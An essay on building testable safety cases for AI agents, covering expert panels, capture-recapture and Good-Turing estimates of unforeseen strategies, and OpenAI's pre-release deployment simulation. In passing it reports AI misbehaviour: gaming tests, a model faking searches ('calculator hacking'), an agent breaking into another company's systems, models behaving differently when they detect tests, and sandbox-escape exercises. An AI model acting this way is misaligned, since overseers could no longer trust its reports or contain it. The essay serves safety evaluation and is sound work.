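ISO 21448 requires carmakers to argue that few unknown hazards remain, and AI developers have started to write similar arguments, called safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, traces the formal method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes.

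Engineers who write safety cases for aircraft or reactors can work through a list of known failure modes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that modern AI systems don't come with such a list. A developer might try to fill the gap by claiming that it anticipated the ways its system could solve a task, but nobody can test the claim in that form.

### Stating the claim

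Suppose a developer has an AI agent that repairs faulty software. To make its claim testable, the developer has to settle the same five things as anyone who says a solution was foreseen.

| What the claim must state | Example |
|---|---|
| Observer | Two panels of five software engineers who did not build the agent |
| Object of foresight | The type of each strategy, at a level of detail fixed by written examples |
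| Date | 1 March, before the first run of version 4 |
| Effort | Two working days per panel, with the task descriptions and the logs of version 3 |
| Threshold | The lists cover at least 95 per cent of runs, and no unlisted harmful type occurs in more than one run in 1,000 |

These panels test the expert sense of "foreseen". Panels of the agent's own builders would test the designer sense.

The threshold has two parts because harmful strategies may be rare. Engineers who listed only the ordinary ways of repairing software could cover 95 per cent of runs and miss every dangerous one. The threshold also determines how many runs the test needs. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing, at least once, a harmful type that occurs in one run in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 runs.

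### Panels, runs and judges

The developer could then adapt the method of dated lists, with which designers can check their own expectations, to outside panels.

1. It freezes the version of the agent, the set of tasks and the rule for when two strategies count as the same type.
2. Each panel writes its own list without consulting the other, and gives a dated copy to someone outside the company.
3. The agent does the tasks, and judges who sat on neither panel group the strategies in its logs into types. Only then do they read the lists and mark each type as listed or unlisted, and as harmful or harmless.
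4. The developer reports the unlisted shares of types and of runs, separately for harmful and harmless strategies.

The order within step 3 matters because a judge who has already read "exploits a weakness in the tests" on a list may put three different tricks under that heading. Having two judges work separately also helps, because readers can then see how often the judges disagree.

Here are invented results for 200 runs.

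| | Types seen | Unlisted types | Runs | Runs with an unlisted type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 25 | 5 (20%) | 190 | 9 (5%) |
| Harmful | 5 | 3 (60%) | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| All | 30 | 8 (27%) | 200 | 13 (6.5%) |

The lists covered 93.5 per cent of runs, so the claim narrowly misses its first threshold. It does much worse on the second. One of the unlisted harmful types appeared twice, which would happen less than 2 per cent of the time if its true rate were one in 1,000. A developer who published only the bottom row would hide that the panels missed most of the harmful types.

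### Estimating what both panels missed

The two lists can also be used to estimate roughly how much the panels overlooked, with a method biologists use to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check how many in a second catch are marked. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* explains that software engineers adopted the method in 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after reviewers have inspected a program.

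Suppose the first panel lists 40 types and the second lists 30, and 20 types are on both lists. Together they have named 50. The second panel named 20 of the first panel's 40, or half. If the panels worked independently, the second should also have named about half of all the types there are. It named 30, so there are about 60 in all, and both panels missed about 10. With *a* and *b* for the lengths of the lists, *c* for the number in common and *N* for the total,

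c / a ≈ b / N, so N ≈ ab / c = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60.

The method assumes that a panel is no more likely to list a type if the other panel listed it, that both panels considered the same tasks, and that the judges matched the entries correctly. If differences in wording led the judges to find only 15 matches, the estimate would rise from 60 to 80.

Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer a range to a single number. In this example, a standard approximation gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 50 to 70, so the panels may have missed anywhere from none to 20 types.

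Two lists are also very few. According to *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and the estimates are substantially too low. El Emam and Laitenberger, however, found that with two inspectors, an estimator that lets them differ in ability, as the formula above does, leads to better decisions than never inspecting again. A developer could easily recruit four or five panels, and probably should.

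With more lists, the developer can count the types that only one panel named. If most types appear on only one list each, many more are probably missing. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) gives an example in which six samples of reports from volunteer testers contain 12 different bugs, 7 of which appear in only one sample. The estimated total is 24 bugs, twice as many as the testers found.

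The main reason to distrust a reassuring result is that the panels may share blind spots. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, conclude that software inspections do not fully meet the assumptions of capture-recapture, which therefore underestimates the number of remaining faults. Suppose there are 100 types, of which 25 are obvious and 75 obscure, and each panel lists an obvious type 80 per cent of the time and an obscure one 20 per cent of the time. On average each panel then lists 35 types, with 19 in common, and the formula gives a total of about 64. Together the panels have listed 51, so they would think they had missed about 13 types when they had missed 49.

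The estimate leaves out any type that nobody on either panel could have thought of. It therefore measures how thorough the panels were, not how far the agent can go beyond them. Panels with different backgrounds, such as one of security testers and one of people who hunt for bugs in video games, would make the estimate more credible.

### Estimating what the runs have not yet shown

The logs contain separate evidence about what the agent might do next, which we can analyze using the Good-Turing estimate.

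Suppose that 12 of the 30 types appeared exactly once in the 200 runs. Then 12 runs, or 6 per cent, each showed a type of strategy that appeared in none of the others. If conditions stay the same, the next run is in much the same position as any of these 200, so the chance that it shows a new type is about 6 per cent.

The algebra gives the same answer. If type *i* has probability pᵢ in each run, the chance that the run after *n* others shows a new type is

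Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

The expected number of types seen exactly once is Σ n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by *n* gives almost the first sum, with *n* − 1 in place of *n*. The estimate doesn't require knowing how many types exist or how common they are, but the runs must be independent, and the agent, the tasks and the rule for sorting types must stay the same. If the judges split types more finely, more types will appear only once and the estimate will rise.

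Most safety cases need a narrower figure, the chance that the next run shows something that is neither in the logs nor on the lists. The developer can estimate it with the same argument by counting only unlisted types. Suppose 6 of the 12 types seen once were unlisted, and 2 of those 6 were harmful. The chance of a new, unlisted type is then about 3 per cent, and the chance of a harmful one is about 1 per cent. The 1 per cent figure rests on two runs, so the true value could plausibly be from 0.1 to 3.6 per cent. Even 0.1 per cent would worry a developer planning thousands of runs a day.

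### Software paths as species

Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applied these estimates to software testing by treating a program's behaviours as species and each test as a captured animal. He used a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program enormous numbers of randomly altered inputs to see if any crash it. He ran it for a week on a widely used image library and counted each path that an input took through the code as a species.

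After 12 hours the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was 447 / 63.6 million, about 7 in a million. Twelve hours later the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million. Over those 12 hours, the fuzzer found about 150 new paths in 61 million inputs, or roughly 2.5 in a million. This is between the two estimates, as expected if the rate was falling.

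Estimating the total number of species was harder. Böhme added to the number already seen an estimate of those still unseen,

f₁² / (2f₂),

where f₁ is the number of species seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. At 12 hours this implied about 6,370 paths. At the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392, and the estimated total had come down to 5,408. The early figure was therefore probably almost a fifth too high. That is good enough to tell a tester to keep going, but not to support a precise claim in a safety case.

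Böhme also forecast how much of the program's code the fuzzer would reach. Eight of his 11 forecasts were within a percentage point. But after ten minutes, when the fuzzer had reached 70.5 per cent of the code, the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7 per cent and the true figure was 83.3. This fuzzer builds on inputs that have already reached new code, so one discovery can lead to many others. AI agents that learn from earlier attempts could produce the same kind of jump. The 1,200 agents at OpenAI were no longer independent trials once they began exchanging messages.

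The week's testing produced no crash. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains how to bound the chance that the next input causes one. A first crash would be a new species, so its chance is at most the chance that the input shows any new species. The developer of the repair agent could use the same bound, 6 per cent, even if the runs had shown nothing harmful. Böhme adds that such figures hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate, which for the agent means the kind of task in the test.

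### Forecasting a behaviour that someone has named

Listing a harmful strategy doesn't tell us how often it will occur. A behaviour that never appears in a few hundred test questions may appear regularly once a model answers millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by Anthropic, presents a way to forecast from a small test how often such behaviours will occur at scale.

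For each question, Jones and colleagues estimate the probability *p* that an answer will show the bad behaviour, for example by asking the question many times. A question that the model nearly always refuses may still have a *p* of one in 10,000. They convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as *p* rises. Among the riskiest questions, the highest expected score grows roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. They draw that line through the ten highest scores in the small test and extend it to larger numbers of questions.

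They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 questions to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, and 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, the share was 72 per cent. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are the most worrying for developers because they make a model look safer than it is.

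A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, but it is much better than concluding that the behaviour won't occur because it was absent from 900 answers. In most of these tests the "behaviour" was one specific harmful sentence, which is easier to measure than every possible way of giving the same help. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later questions would resemble earlier ones, though they acknowledge that people who want to misuse a model will adapt their questions to it.

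The method can measure how often a type of behaviour occurs only after somebody has named that type, so it cannot reveal types that nobody listed.

### A claim that OpenAI tested

The closest thing to a full test of a foreseeability claim comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations between people and an older ChatGPT model, removed the model's last answer from each, and had the new model, GPT-5.4, write a replacement. They then counted the bad answers in 20 categories, such as inventing facts or lying about a tool's results, to forecast how often each kind would occur after release.

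In March 2026, before the release, the company's researchers registered three hypotheses. One was that GPT-5.4 would show no misaligned behaviour outside the list at or above a rate of about 2.9 per 100,000. They had a written rule for deciding whether a behaviour fell outside the list. The claim includes an observer (the researchers), an object (types of misaligned behaviour), a date and a threshold, but not how much effort went into the list.

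They derived the threshold from the sample size of about 700,000 conversations. A behaviour at the threshold rate would appear about 20 times on average, with about a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They allowed for up to ten unlisted types, so the chance that any of them would be that common and still appear fewer than ten times is at most 5 per cent. The audit of real conversations found no new type.

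This result depends on the assumption that the audit never misses a type that appears ten times. The only evidence for that is one case, in which an earlier model, GPT-5.1, sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that the audit would have caught this "calculator hacking" before release. The sample also left out business customers and the coding tool Codex, so it would not have included an agent breaking into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did that July.

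The forecasts of how often each listed behaviour would occur were less impressive. The typical forecast across all the models studied was off by a factor of 1.5. For calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model worked about as well overall, though the simulation did better where rates changed a lot.

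They also revised their forecasts after the release but before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, and they published both versions. A developer that wants outsiders to trust its safety case should do the same with its lists.

### New versions, recognised tests and rare disasters

An estimate made on one version of a system may not apply to the next. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so more runs with GPT-5 would not have revealed it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes a safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. For AI, this means repeating the panels and runs for each new version and whenever a developer gives an old version new tools.

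A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of records from each group of conventional tests as tests, but mislabelled only 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests. If an agent avoids a strategy whenever it notices a test, the strategy won't appear in the logs of those tests, and a Good-Turing estimate based on them won't reflect it.

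Simulated conversations help, since GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1 per cent of them as tests. Simulation is harder for agents because they read files, run commands and contact other computers. OpenAI had another model imitate the responses to these actions, and improved the imitation until a model trying to tell real runs from simulated ones did no better than chance. This shows that the simulations are realistic for ordinary coding work, but it is weaker evidence that they are realistic enough to convince an agent actively looking for signs of a test.

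Finally, the number of missed strategies may matter much less than the damage one of them does. Suppose the panels missed ten minor types of strategy, each of which occurs in one run in 100 and costs £10. Together these cost an average of £1 per run. If the panels also missed one type that occurs once in ten million runs and causes £1 billion of damage, that type costs an average of £100 per run. Listing the ten minor types would greatly improve the developer's score but leave nearly all the risk in place.

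Random sampling is a poor way to find such a strategy. OpenAI says its simulations cannot measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but would happen about a hundred times a day in a service that handled a billion conversations a day. Developers can instead search for such failures by trying to provoke the worst behaviour they can. Jones and colleagues warn that this can also mislead, because searchers may look in the wrong place or find failures too rare to matter.

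Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has also been having teams of its strongest models try to escape from its sandboxes, the closed environments in which it trains and tests AI. This tests the barrier directly, so it can reveal a weakness even if no panel listed the strategy that exploits it. But later models may get through a barrier that stops today's.
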